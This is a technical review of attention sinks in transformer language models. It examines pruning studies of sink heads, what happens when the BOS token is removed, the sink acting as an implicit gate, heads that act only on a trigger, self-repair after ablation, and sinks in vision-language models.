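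The average gate value of 0.116 doesn't show how far heads have switched from attention sinks to gates as a way to do nothing. If every gate were at 0.116, a model could make its value vectors 8.6 times longer and produce the same outputs as with fully open gates. The average could also come from heads with about one channel in nine open and the rest closed, and those heads would not necessarily be dormant. Per-head gates avoid this second problem because one number controls the head's whole output.

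An average over the whole model also cannot show whether closed gates are more common in later layers. Qiu and colleagues give gate values for each layer in an appendix, but these alone would not show whether closed gates replace sinks as the reason some heads write little. A fair test would train models with and without per-head gates on the same data, then compare the size of head outputs relative to the residual stream in each layer. If closed gates do replace sinks, the two models should have similar shares of idle heads in each layer.

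*SATFormer* (2026) provides indirect evidence from gates that control how much each head can draw on value vectors from the first layer. In later layers, the gates are open wider on average, and fewer are exactly zero. Gate values also vary more between heads, and the largest are concentrated in a subset of late heads. Some late heads therefore seem to benefit from additional information, which is evidence against the idea that nearly all of them have no more information to gather. But these gates control an extra input, so a head with an open gate could still contribute little to the residual stream.

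Qiu and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with 28 and 48 layers on 400 billion tokens, using the same learning rate. Per-channel gates lowered perplexity by 0.095 in the 28-layer model and by 0.133 in the 48-layer model. Gates may therefore help a model make better use of extra layers, but the difference is small enough that confirming it would require repeated training runs.

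## What is lost when sink heads are removed?

Removing an eighth of a model's heads, chosen for their attention to the first token, barely changes its scores on multiple-choice tests. The same removal can lower one model's school mathematics score by more than half and another's only slightly. Two large studies show that many heads contribute little to a particular test, but neither shows that sink heads in general do nothing. Removing the BOS token instead can do far more damage, because the heads remain in place and their attention shifts to other tokens.

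### Pruning the heads with the highest sink scores

Sok and colleagues first zeroed one head at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured MMLU accuracy. Removing any head with a high first-token sink score left accuracy close to the baseline. Results for low-scoring heads varied more, and removing some of them lowered accuracy, most clearly in Gemma-3-4B. The researchers attribute the clearer effect in Gemma to its smaller number of heads (272, compared with 1,024 in Llama and 1,152 in Qwen), so fewer of them are likely to be redundant.

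They then pruned many heads at once, meaning that they removed the same heads for every input. They ranked the heads by sink scores measured on MMLU questions and zeroed the part of the output matrix that belongs to each of the highest-scoring heads. They left the first and last layers alone and did not retrain or rescale the model afterwards. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text:

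| Model | Accuracy, intact | 12.5% pruned | 25% pruned | Perplexity, intact | 12.5% pruned | 25% pruned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.648 | 0.641 | 0.624 | 10.21 | 11.27 | 16.03 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.716 | – | 0.694 | 10.18 | – | 13.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.673 | 0.669 | 0.631 | 7.71 | 11.25 | 20.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.649 | 0.643 | 0.602 | 17.31 | 19.87 | 34.87 |

Pruning 12.5% of heads lowers accuracy by at most 0.007. With 25% pruned, Llama-3.1-8B keeps 94% of its accuracy, but its perplexity is 2.7 times as high.

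Accuracy can hide damage from pruning because a multiple-choice test only requires the right answer to rank first. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 0.88 and the only other option 0.12. If pruning changes these to 0.73 and 0.27, the model still gets the question right, but its prediction is worse, which shows up as higher perplexity.

The average also includes the points a model would get by guessing, about 0.34 on these eight tests. Llama-3.1-8B at 25% pruning keeps 87% of its margin over chance. On MMLU, its accuracy falls from 0.653 to 0.524, a loss of about a third of its margin over chance on that test.

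Tasks that require the model to write out an answer show larger and less even losses. With 12.5% of heads pruned, the scores on GSM8K, the programming test HumanEval and the factual test TriviaQA changed as follows:

| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.392 → 0.263 | 0.348 → 0.341 | 0.605 → 0.588 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.715 → 0.667 | 0.427 → 0.402 | 0.747 → 0.714 |
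| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.491 → 0.445 | 0.366 → 0.329 | 0.704 → 0.634 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.861 → 0.317 | 0.750 → 0.543 | 0.442 → 0.376 |

After pruning, Qwen3-4B keeps 99% of its multiple-choice accuracy but only 37% of its GSM8K score. This may be because GSM8K requires longer answers, in which small errors can accumulate. If pruning added a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each of 100 steps, only 37% of the answers that used to be right would still be right. But Gemma-3-12B keeps 93% of its GSM8K score, so answer length can't be the whole explanation.

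Another possible reason for Qwen's loss is that the researchers chose which heads to remove using MMLU, then tested the pruned model on mathematics. A head that attends to the first token during MMLU questions may attend to numbers during a calculation, much as one Llama-2-7B head is dormant on prose but active on code. Measuring sink scores on GSM8K problems before pruning would show how much of the loss comes from choosing heads on a different task.

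Pruning also hurt long-document summaries. On GovReport, a test based on government reports, the score fell from 0.270 to 0.140 in Gemma-3-4B, and by a little over a fifth in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

Removing much more attention makes the model unusable. Sok and colleagues ranked the layers of Gemma-3-4B by average sink score and removed whole attention blocks until 12.5% of the model's parameters were gone, which took 23 of the 34 blocks. Perplexity rose to about 2.5 million, and accuracy fell to 0.331, about the level of guessing. Because the 23 blocks included some with low sink scores, the result shows that there is a limit to how much attention can be removed, but it is little evidence about sink heads in particular.

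### Choosing heads afresh for each input

For every question, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues scored each head while the model was running and zeroed those that passed a threshold, so a head could be off for one question and on for the next. They compared 12 scores, based on six measures of attention weights, value vector lengths and head output lengths, each calculated with and without division by the layer average. Each score had seven thresholds, designed to remove up to about 30% of heads.

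They tested 14 models on MMLU and recorded the largest share of heads that each score could remove while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. The table shows seven of the models:

| Model | Chosen by first-token attention | Best of the other 11 scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.34% | 8.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
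| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

A head's output norm relative to the layer average was among the three best scores in 13 of the 14 models. Measuring the output after the output matrix made little difference. In three models, an average of 8.29% of heads could be removed using that version, compared with 8.60% using the usual version and 2.64% using first-token attention.

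The share of heads that can be removed depends on the test. It averaged 21.38% on PIQA and 14.45% on WinoGrande, again using the best alternative score for each model. Selecting heads by first-token attention gave erratic results. In Llama-3.1-8B, 8.56% of heads could be removed this way on MMLU but none on PIQA, while in the instruction-tuned version the share was 1.01% on MMLU and 31.30% on PIQA. Yet the researchers found that fine-tuning hardly changed the distribution of attention scores in these models. Part of the variation may come from the sharp 1% cutoff, since a small change in accuracy can decide whether a threshold passes.

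Selecting heads by first-token attention worked worst in the OLMo-2 models, where at most 2.14% of heads could be removed on MMLU. OLMo-2 uses two sink tokens, and its first-token scores on MMLU are so low that a selected head can give more than 90% of its attention to other tokens. The score therefore often selects heads that aren't first-token sink heads, so the poor result doesn't show that sink heads are important in these models.

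The two studies agree fairly well on Llama-3.1-8B. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove 8.56% of its heads, chosen by first-token attention, before MMLU accuracy fell by more than 1%. When Sok and colleagues pruned 12.5%, accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.634.

Studies seem to disagree about whether a head's attention or its output is the better guide to which heads to remove. Sok and colleagues compared pruning by sink score with Wanda-SP, which multiplies the size of a model's weights by the size of their inputs. The inputs to the output matrix are the head outputs, so applying Wanda-SP there is close to using a weighted head output norm. But pruning by sink score kept more multiple-choice accuracy in all four models. In Llama-3.1-8B at 25% pruning, average accuracy was 0.631 with sink scores and 0.572 with Wanda-SP.

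The results may differ because the methods compare layers differently. The best score in the per-input study is relative to the layer average. The Wanda-SP formula makes no such adjustment, so it could select too many heads from layers where all vectors are short. Wanda-SP gave lower perplexity than sink scores in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, so how it ranks against other methods depends on what the researcher wants to preserve.

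### Does harmless removal mean that a head is idle?

Removing a single head is a weak test of whether it is idle, because most heads pass. Suppose all idle heads and 95% of working heads can be removed one at a time without a measurable loss. If half of all heads are idle, a head that passes the test has a 51% chance of being idle, up from 50%. Other heads may also compensate for the missing one.

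In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, removing early-layer heads one at a time also had little effect, even though these heads had low sink scores. A head can therefore be removable without being a sink head. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that earlier research on machine translation found that many heads could be removed with little loss.

Depth is another possible explanation. Sok and colleagues found the highest sink scores mainly in deeper layers, so pruning by sink score mostly removes deep heads. If deep heads are easy to remove for some other reason, such as having small outputs relative to the residual stream, a high sink score would predict that removing a head is harmless but wouldn't explain why.

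Neither study separates these possibilities by comparing sink heads with other heads in the same layer. For head removal, Sok and colleagues compare their method only with Wanda-SP and Mag-SP, a similar method that uses weights alone, and not with random selection. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues do test random selection, but they draw the heads from the whole model, so the random set can have a different mix of early and late layers than the selected set. The heads selected by relative output norm are spread through the model, so depth is a less likely explanation for that score's success. Depth remains a likely explanation for the success of first-token attention in models whose strongest sinks are in deep layers.

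Sok and colleagues controlled for depth when they removed whole layers. They compared removing the layers with the highest average sink scores to removing the same number of layers from the end of the network, keeping the last layer. Removing layers by sink score left accuracy higher in Gemma-3-4B (0.589 against 0.439), Gemma-3-12B (0.547 against 0.466) and Qwen3-4B (0.570 against 0.541), but lower in Llama-3.1-8B (0.390 against 0.426). Sink scores therefore contain information beyond depth in at least three models. But removing a layer also removes its feed-forward block, so the result can't be attributed to its attention heads.

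A direct test would compare removing the heads with the highest sink scores in each layer against removing the same number of heads chosen at random from that layer. This would work best in layers with a wide range of scores, because if every head in a layer is a sink head, the test could only compare stronger sinks with weaker ones.

Removing heads separately for each input can remove more of them than pruning, which removes the same heads for every input. If one head is dormant only on prose and another only on code, per-input removal can switch off one of them on either kind of text, but pruning either head would harm the model on one kind. The average of 12.18% is therefore an estimate of the share of heads a model can do without on a single question, and the share it never needs may be smaller.

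Even on a single input, a head's low average output can hide a brief but important contribution. Suppose a head writes a vector of norm 0.01 at 2,999 positions and one of norm 5 at the remaining position. Its average output norm is 0.012, almost as low as that of a head that writes a vector of norm 0.01 at every position. Zeroing the first head may not affect a multiple-choice answer, which depends on the prediction at the last position, but it could affect a long generated text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test generation, because wrongly removing a single head at one step can spoil all the text generated afterward.

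Small contributions can also add up, so a group of heads could have a considerable effect even if each head is nearly a no-op. If 256 heads, a quarter of the number in Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote a vector of norm 0.1, the sum would have a norm of about 1.6 if the vectors pointed in unrelated directions and 25.6 if they all pointed the same way.

Zero-ablating many sink heads together may exaggerate the loss of information, because much of what it removes may be a constant vector that later layers depend on. Sok and colleagues took their baselines from FLAP, a pruning method that restores the average output of the parts it removes, but they left this correction out to compare the selection methods on equal terms. Repeating the Llama-3.1-8B experiment with the correction would show how much of the rise in perplexity comes from the missing constant.

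These problems can push the estimate up or down, but the number of sink heads is clearly a poor estimate of how many heads a model can lose. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a sink rate of 94% in Llama-3.1-8B on texts of up to 64 tokens. On MMLU, only 17% of the model's heads could be removed within the 1% limit using the best score. The MMLU prompts are much longer, which would lower the sink rate, but a gap this large probably also reflects sink heads that still contribute something, alone or together.

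### Why removing the BOS token can do more damage

Sok and colleagues suggest that a model may depend on the BOS token while being able to lose some of the heads that attend to it. Softmax shows how both can be true. Suppose that a head gives the BOS token a share $b$ of its attention. Its output is

$$o = b\,v_{\text{BOS}} + \sum_{j \ge 2} a_j v_j$$

where $a_j$ is the weight on each other token. If the BOS token disappears and the other scores stay the same, softmax scales up the remaining weights until they sum to one:

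$$o' = \frac{1}{1-b} \sum_{j \ge 2} a_j v_j$$

When a head places a share $b = 0.95$ of its attention on the BOS token, deleting that token makes the contribution from the other tokens 20 times as large. The made-up sink head from the first section had an output norm of at most 0.345, so zeroing the head can change the residual stream by no more than that. Deleting the BOS token instead would leave only the other tokens' value vectors, which have norm 5. The head's output could then also reach norm 5, adding information that had been kept out of the residual stream.

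Deleting the BOS token also affects nearly all sink heads at once, whereas pruning a quarter of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B would leave more than 700 of its roughly 960 sink heads in place, with the BOS token still available to them. *the curious case of the bos token*, a LessWrong blog post, shows how widely a change to this one token can affect attention in GPT-2 small. Scaling up the largest channel of the BOS token's normalised vector increased attention to the token in 99.9% of the combinations of head and position in layers 4 to 11. Scaling that channel down had the opposite effect.

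A change at the sink token can be very damaging even when every head remains in place. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that process several kinds of media and disabled the channels that mark a sink, only at the language model's main sink token. All four reported scores on AVHBench, an audiovisual test, fell to zero. Disabling the same channels at a random token from a group identified by a different sink test left scores between 52.67 and 80.02, close to the baseline.

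Deleting the BOS token doesn't always have such severe effects, because some models can make another token into a sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero and colleagues trained small models with different uses of the BOS token, while Peng and colleagues tested released models. Sink rates in the table are comparable only within a row:

| Model | Sink rate with BOS | Without BOS | Loss with BOS | Without BOS |
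|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small model, BOS always first in training | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Small model, BOS not always first | 83.33% | 50.24% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.69% | 89.40% | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.45% | 1.87% | 2.44 | 2.39 |

In the first row, no other token becomes a sink, and the rise in loss multiplies perplexity by about 130. In the second row, the model keeps many of its sinks and its loss barely rises. Since the two models predict text equally well with the BOS token, the difference comes from how they learned to form a sink during training.

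Llama-3.1-8B recovers from losing the BOS token within two layers. In later layers, its sink rate is 95.39% with the token and 95.35% without it. The new first token becomes the sink, which fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that almost any token can develop massive activations in first position. It is less clear why the small model in the first row couldn't do the same, since Llama's texts also start with a BOS token. The small models had far fewer parameters and much less training, so they may never have learned a second way to recognise the first position.

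Mistral-7B doesn't fit the simple softmax explanation. Nearly all its first-token sinks disappear, yet its loss falls slightly. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding-window attention. The first token eventually drops out of the local window, so they argue that the model must have learned other ways to keep heads inactive. They did not identify these ways, and a low first-token score does not show where the attention went. Measuring head output norms in Mistral with and without the BOS token would show whether its heads stay inactive after the sink disappears.

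A model can also benefit from attending less to the BOS token while keeping it. *BOS Summary* (2026) changes the attention mask while a model reads its prompt, so that the BOS token's vector depends on the input. Attention to the BOS token fell in all five combinations of model and input type tested, and more attention went to tokens in the prompt. Performance improved across model families. Because the method changes both what the BOS token contains and how much attention it receives, the improvement could come from either change.

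## Could sink heads be doing work that removal tests miss?

Some sink heads have effects that don't show up in an average test score. The clearest cases are heads that are dormant at most positions and act only after a particular trigger, such as an apostrophe. Other sink heads might add a constant vector that later layers depend on, compensate when another head is missing, or pass on information stored at a sink. The evidence for these possibilities is weaker, and a sink at the BOS token cannot store information about the prompt.

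### What a BOS token cannot carry

With a causal mask, the first position attends only to itself, so each layer's result there depends only on that layer's input at the same position. If $x_1^{(l)}$ is the first position's residual stream vector after layer $l$, and $F_l$ stands for everything the layer does to it, then

$$x_1^{(l)} = F_l\left(x_1^{(l-1)}\right)$$

A fixed BOS token has the same initial vector $x_1^{(0)}$ in every text, so its vector, keys and values at each layer are also the same in every text. *BOS Summary* starts from the resulting limitation that later tokens attend to the BOS token repeatedly but retrieve no information about the input from it.

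Guo and colleagues note that OLMo has no BOS token, and that the first token of the text becomes the sink instead. That token's representation can encode which token it is, but nothing about the words after it.

The attention a head gives the BOS token can still vary with the prompt. If the head gives it weight $b_i$ at position $i$, the BOS token contributes $b_i v_{\text{BOS}}$ to the head's output there. This vector has a fixed direction and a variable length, so each head can pass one number per position to later layers. Suppose $v_{\text{BOS}}$ has norm 3 and the weight falls from 0.95 to 0.05 whenever another token matches the head's query. The norm of the BOS token's contribution then falls from 2.85 to 0.15, and a later layer could use that drop as a sign that the head had found a match.

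Unlike the first token, a full stop at position 50 can attend to the 49 tokens before it, so its value vector can reflect them. Once it develops a massive activation, though, normalisation shrinks every other channel and less of this context survives. The secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues describe also point in almost the same direction as the first token, so they can carry little that is specific to the text. A delimiter can therefore pass on context most easily through heads that attend to it before its massive activation appears.

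### The sink as a gate

If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output comes entirely from the other tokens. Let $b$ be the weight on the sink and $a_j$ the weight on each other token. Multiplying and dividing by $1-b$ gives

$$o = \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} a_j v_j = (1-b) \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} \frac{a_j}{1-b}\, v_j$$

The fractions $a_j/(1-b)$ sum to one, so the sum on the right is the output the head would have without the sink. The factor $1-b$ scales that output, just as a per-head gate does. If the output without the sink would have norm 5, a head with 0.95 of its attention on the sink has an output of norm 0.25.

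*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, which gives this derivation, also shows that the gate has the form of a sigmoid. If $s_j$ are the scores before softmax and $S$ is the sum of $e^{s_j}$ over all tokens except the sink, then

$$1-b = \frac{S}{e^{s_{\text{sink}}} + S} = \sigma\left(\ln S - s_{\text{sink}}\right)$$

If a sink has a score of 6 and 100 other tokens each have a score of 0, the gate is 0.20. If one of those tokens matches the query and its score rises to 8, the gate rises to 0.88, and 97% of the attention outside the sink goes to that token. The same scores determine both whether the head writes and what it writes, whereas the trained gates described earlier depend only on the current token's vector.

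The implicit gate also has a weakness that trained gates lack, because it can open in a long text even when nothing matches the query. With 10,000 other tokens at a score of 0, its value is 0.96. To keep the gate closed in a long text, the head needs a larger gap between the sink's score and the rest.

The same paper measures a head's importance by averaging $1-b$ over all tokens. By this measure, a few heads in Llama-3.1-8B are consistently important, while many others have very low scores. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next show similar patterns in their own gates. The imbalance grew early in training and then levelled off. Adding a training penalty for unequal use of heads improved performance in models of 0.6 to 2 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that the low-scoring heads waste capacity.

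A low average gate value, like a low average output norm, can hide brief activity. A gate that is fully open at one position in fifty and shut at the others averages only 0.02, but the head may be essential where the gate opens. The improvement from balancing also doesn't show that the low-scoring heads were idle, because heads trained under a penalty may learn different functions from the heads they replace.

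### Heads that act on a trigger

In 2024, Guo and colleagues demonstrated an attention head that is active only at certain positions. They trained a one-layer, single-head transformer on an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy, in which each text is a BOS token followed by characters. After most characters, the next one is random, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare's text. After a trigger ("t", "e" or a space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger, so "at" leads to "ata".

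The model's feed-forward block learned the random transitions, which depend only on the current character, and its attention head learned to copy. The head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the BOS token everywhere else. Zeroing the head did not affect predictions after ordinary characters, but it made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing. The head would therefore have looked nearly useless in a removal test dominated by ordinary characters.

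For a full-sized model, Guo and colleagues relied mainly on the Llama-2-7B head that is dormant on Wikipedia prose and active on GitHub code. They chose it because the condition that activates it was easy to interpret, and they report that many other heads also change with context. Their result shows that such heads exist in a trained language model, but not what share of sink heads they make up.

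The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B switches on and off within a single sentence. In Barbero and colleagues' example from *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, the BOS token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head writes a substantial vector only when it attends to an apostrophe as the preceding token. Two of the sentence's 18 tokens follow an apostrophe. If the head gave the BOS token all its attention at the other 16 positions, its sink score would be 0.89, high enough for a pruning method to select it early.

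The effect of removing such a head is easy to miss in average scores. Suppose one token in 1,000 follows the trigger, and removing the head raises the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss rises by only 0.002, which raises a perplexity of 10.00 to 10.02. To detect the damage, researchers would need to remove the head and look at the tokens whose predictions worsen most.

A more recent test went through the heads of a working model one at a time. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* reports the effect of removing single heads from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, sound and text. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the part of AVHBench that tests whether sound misleads the model about what a video shows:

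| Head | Sink score | Change after removal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.755 | +0.88 |
| Layer 11, head 6 | 0.700 | +0.62 |
| Layer 18, head 12 | 0.663 | +0.26 |
| Layer 14, head 12 | 0.750 | −1.32 |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 0.877 | −2.55 |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 0.776 | −3.43 |

The head in layer 15 and the head in layer 24 have nearly the same sink score, but removing one helped slightly and removing the other did clear harm. On this evidence, a sink score does not predict what a head contributes to a task. However, these examples come from the two ends of the range of results, and with hundreds of heads to test, some changes of around one point would arise by chance. The larger losses are less likely to be due to chance. The paper attributes them to information in the sinks' value vectors, but the same losses would occur if the heads attend to other tokens at a few critical positions.

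If sink heads do conditional work, their attention should change with the input, and it changes more in some layers than in others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that texts with strong and weak first-token sinks differed in the middle and late layers. *SAGE* (2026), which studied models that answer questions about images, found that early and late layers usually attend to the same regions of an image whatever the question, while the middle layers respond more to the question. The two findings differ for the late layers, but they concern different sinks. The first is about how much attention goes to the start of a text, and the second is about which image tokens receive attention. Both findings make the middle layers the more promising place to look for heads that switch on and off.

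### A constant that later layers may need

A sink whose value vector is not small works like a bias, a fixed term that many neural networks add explicitly. If zero-ablation did much more damage than mean-ablation, that would suggest the model depends on this fixed term.

Training can give a sink's value vector a useful job even in a simple model. In their analysis of Bigram-Backcopy, Guo and colleagues let the head's output feed directly into the scores for the next character. Let $\alpha$ be the sink's attention score, $\beta$ its value vector, and $u$ the sum of the value vectors of the $n$ other tokens, which all have scores of zero. At an ordinary character the head writes

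$$\frac{e^{\alpha}\beta + u}{e^{\alpha} + n}$$

The term $u$ is unwanted, because the feed-forward block already predicts ordinary characters correctly. Guo and colleagues proved that the loss is at its minimum when

$$\beta = c\,\mathbf{1} - e^{-\alpha} u$$

for any number $c$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. With this value, the two $u$ terms cancel. What remains adds the same amount to every character's score, which does not change the predicted probabilities. The sink's value vector thus cancels what leaks in from the other tokens. The proof assumes that $u$ is the same at every position. In real text it varies, so a constant could cancel only its average.

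Zero-ablating this head at an ordinary character would do no harm, because it removes both the leak and the correction. Zeroing only the sink's value vector would leave the leak uncorrected. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports this second kind of experiment on pretrained language models, with negligible loss of performance. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that heads do important constant work at the first token, because the heads keep their gates and everything they gather from other tokens.

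The study of Qwen2.5-Omni reaches the opposite conclusion, that the sink supplies a shared signal that organises all the other tokens' vectors. In one test, the researchers rotated head outputs towards the sink's value vector without changing the outputs' length. Three AVHBench scores rose by between 0.31 and 0.70 points, and attention to the sink fell. They argue that the model no longer needed to attend to the sink to get its signal. The gains are consistent with the sink supplying a useful shared signal, but they are small, and an adjustment can improve a model without restoring anything the model normally uses.

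In another test, they zeroed the largest channel of the sink's key, which removed most of the attention to the sink. Accuracy on DailyOmni, a set of questions about everyday videos, fell from 54.14% to 48.62% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 51.71% to 37.76% in video-SALMONN2+. As with deleting the BOS token, this opens the gate, so accuracy could have fallen because of what the head now adds, rather than because the sink supplies anything useful.

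The interventions differ in which part of a head's output they change:

| Intervention | The sink's contribution | The other tokens' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the sink's value vector | Removed | Unchanged |
| Zero-ablate the head | Removed | Removed |
| Mean-ablate the head | Average kept | Average kept |
| Delete the sink or disable its key | Removed or reduced | Amplified |

Only the test in the first row isolates the constant. Running that test on Qwen2.5-Omni would show whether the model really differs from the text-only models or whether the two studies tested different things.

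### Do idle heads serve as backups?

Removing a head can look harmless because later components make up for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers while a language model recalled facts, and found that another attention layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

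*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the result from whole layers to single heads, and from particular tasks to the full range of text that models train on. It found self-repair in many later layers of several models, though the repair was imperfect and noisy, and varied in amount from head to head. Where self-repair occurs, a removal test understates what the head does in the intact model.

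Self-repair can occur without a dormant head becoming active, however, because part of it comes from active heads that oppose the missing one less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Three heads copy the right name to the output, and two later heads, known as negative heads, lower its score. The negative heads attend to the name partly because the copying heads have already promoted it, so they suppress it less when the copying heads are removed.

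To measure repair, the study compared each later component's contribution before the removal, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. The share of the total repair due to component $c$ is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the repair. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the copying heads add 3 to the name's score and the negative heads subtract 1.5, for a total of 1.5. When the copying heads are removed, the negative heads subtract only 0.5, so the total falls to −0.5. That is a drop of 2 instead of 3, and the difference of 1 counts as repair even though no idle head has become active. McGrath and colleagues found similar suppression in late feed-forward blocks, which lower the score of whichever token is currently most likely.

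Some of the remaining 61% could come from genuine backups, but these studies measure what components contribute to the prediction, not whether the compensating heads had been attending to a sink. A direct test would remove an active head and record the gates of later sink heads. If those heads serve as backups, their attention should shift away from the sink and their outputs should grow.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how language models recover from corrupted text, and tests whether the recovery depends on particular heads. In a model with eight heads per layer, the researchers disable four, six or eight heads in one layer at a time by making each head attend equally to all the tokens it can see. They call this mean-ablation, but it averages over tokens in the same text, not over the head's outputs in many texts. This removes a sink head's gate, so a head that had been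 writing almost nothing would start adding an average of the whole text. A fall in accuracy could therefore come from disturbing an idle head, and would not prove that the head had been helping with the recovery.

Backups could also explain the pruning results, but so could many small independent contributions. Sok and colleagues could remove single sink heads with little effect, but removing a quarter of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B greatly raised its perplexity. If heads have backups, removing many at once removes the replacements too. But the increase amounts to 0.98 in average loss, or about 0.004 for each of roughly 250 heads, which is too small to notice when only one head is removed.

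### Information stored at later sinks

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) gives the most developed account of how sinks could carry information. It proposes a "catch, tag, release" mechanism, in which a sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, the head adds the same vector to all of them as a tag, and later layers use the tag to treat the group as a unit. This requires the sink's value vector to be substantial, so a head that tags tokens is a sink head but is not dormant.

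They prove that a two-layer attention model can use this mechanism to average the numbers after a separator. For example, the correct answer for the text 4, separator, 1, 3 is 2. Each number $x$ enters the model as the vector $(x, -1)$, and the separator enters as $(0, -100)$. In the first layer, the attention score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. The 1 and the 3 each have a score of 100 with the separator and at most 13 with any number, so almost all their attention goes to the separator.

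The value matrix discards the first coordinate and reverses the sign of the second, so the head adds $(0, 100)$ to both tokens, which become $(1, 99)$ and $(3, 99)$. The 4 comes before the separator and can attend only to itself, which turns it into $(4, 0)$. The separator becomes $(0, 0)$. The second layer attends to tokens with a large second coordinate, so it splits its attention equally between the 1 and the 3 and outputs their average.

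The separator in this proof has the same vector in every text, so it stores none of the text's content. It is useful because its position determines which tokens can attend to it. A lone BOS token could not mark a boundary this way, because every other token comes after it and would receive the same tag. But if some tokens attend to the BOS token and others to a delimiter, the difference between their tags can still carry information, even though the BOS token's vector never changes.

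Zhang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. In one layer 3 head, later tokens attended to two sinks, and the head's outputs formed two clusters according to which sink each token attended to. The same grouping appeared in the residual stream at layer 17. The tags evidently last until that layer, but the clusters do not show that later layers use them.

To look for evidence that the model uses sinks, the researchers compared ways of compressing it by 50%. OATS, which keeps the low-rank structure they believe causes sinks, preserved a sink that two other methods destroyed. All the compressed models had similar MMLU scores when the prompt contained no worked examples. With up to five examples, the OATS model scored higher than the others, one of which did not improve at all. This fits the idea that tags help to separate one example from the next. But the methods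 change weights throughout the model, so the difference could have causes unrelated to sinks. A more specific test would be to erase only the tag from the residual stream after layer 3, then test the model with and without examples.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that tagging describes only the sinks later in the text, and that sinks at the first token switch heads off or supply a bias. This distinction agrees with the causal mask. The revised version of their paper, *Attention Sinks*, likewise calls the first token a prompt-independent sink and punctuation a prompt-dependent one.

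### Sinks in vision-language models

Several papers on models that combine images and text describe sinks as stores of global information. Whether this is possible depends on which tokens the sink could attend to. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) examines sinks that form in the image encoder, which processes a picture before the language model receives it. The encoder has no causal mask, so any of its tokens can gather information from the whole picture. Ordinary tokens were relevant mainly to their neighbours, while sink tokens were relevant to tokens spread across the foreground or the background. A sink inherited from the encoder can therefore bring information about the whole image into the language model, though a BOS token placed before it cannot.

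*Let ViT Speak* (2026) describes a model in which the image tokens come first and can all attend to one another, while the text after them follows a causal mask. The text attends heavily to the first image token, and the paper suggests that this token acts as a compact carrier of the image's content. This is possible because the first image token can attend to all the others. The paper also describes early tokens in ordinary language models, especially the first, as shared carriers of context. But in those models the first token can attend only to itself, so it cannot carry context from the tokens after it, and the fourth can carry only what the first four contain.

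A similar problem affects one finding about Qwen2.5-Omni. The researchers ranked the video and audio tokens by how well they matched the sink's query at layer 5. Keeping only the top 20% raised accuracy slightly, from 70.91% to 71.38%, while random pruning lowered it. The same ranking at layer 3 did worse than random pruning. The researchers infer that the sink had gathered enough context by layer 5. If the sink is the first token, it cannot have gathered any context, because its query at layer 5 is the same for every input. A fixed query could still pick out tokens that tend to be informative, and layer 5 may work better than layer 3 because the other tokens' keys have changed.

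*BOS Summary* changes the mask in a single layer so that the BOS token can attend to the prompt. Average accuracy on four image benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting in four models, rising from 77.26% to 78.62% in Qwen3-VL-8B, for example. These gains show that a sink can be made into a useful store of information. They also confirm that the unmodified BOS token was not one, since otherwise the mask would not have needed changing.

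A similar change to Qwen2.5-Omni and video-SALMONN2+ had much less effect. The researchers removed the mask for sink tokens in all layers from the one where the sinks first appear to the second-last. The head outputs for those tokens stayed almost the same, and accuracy rose by only 0.09 to 0.25 points. Normalisation may explain this, since new content barely changes a vector that a few huge values already dominate.

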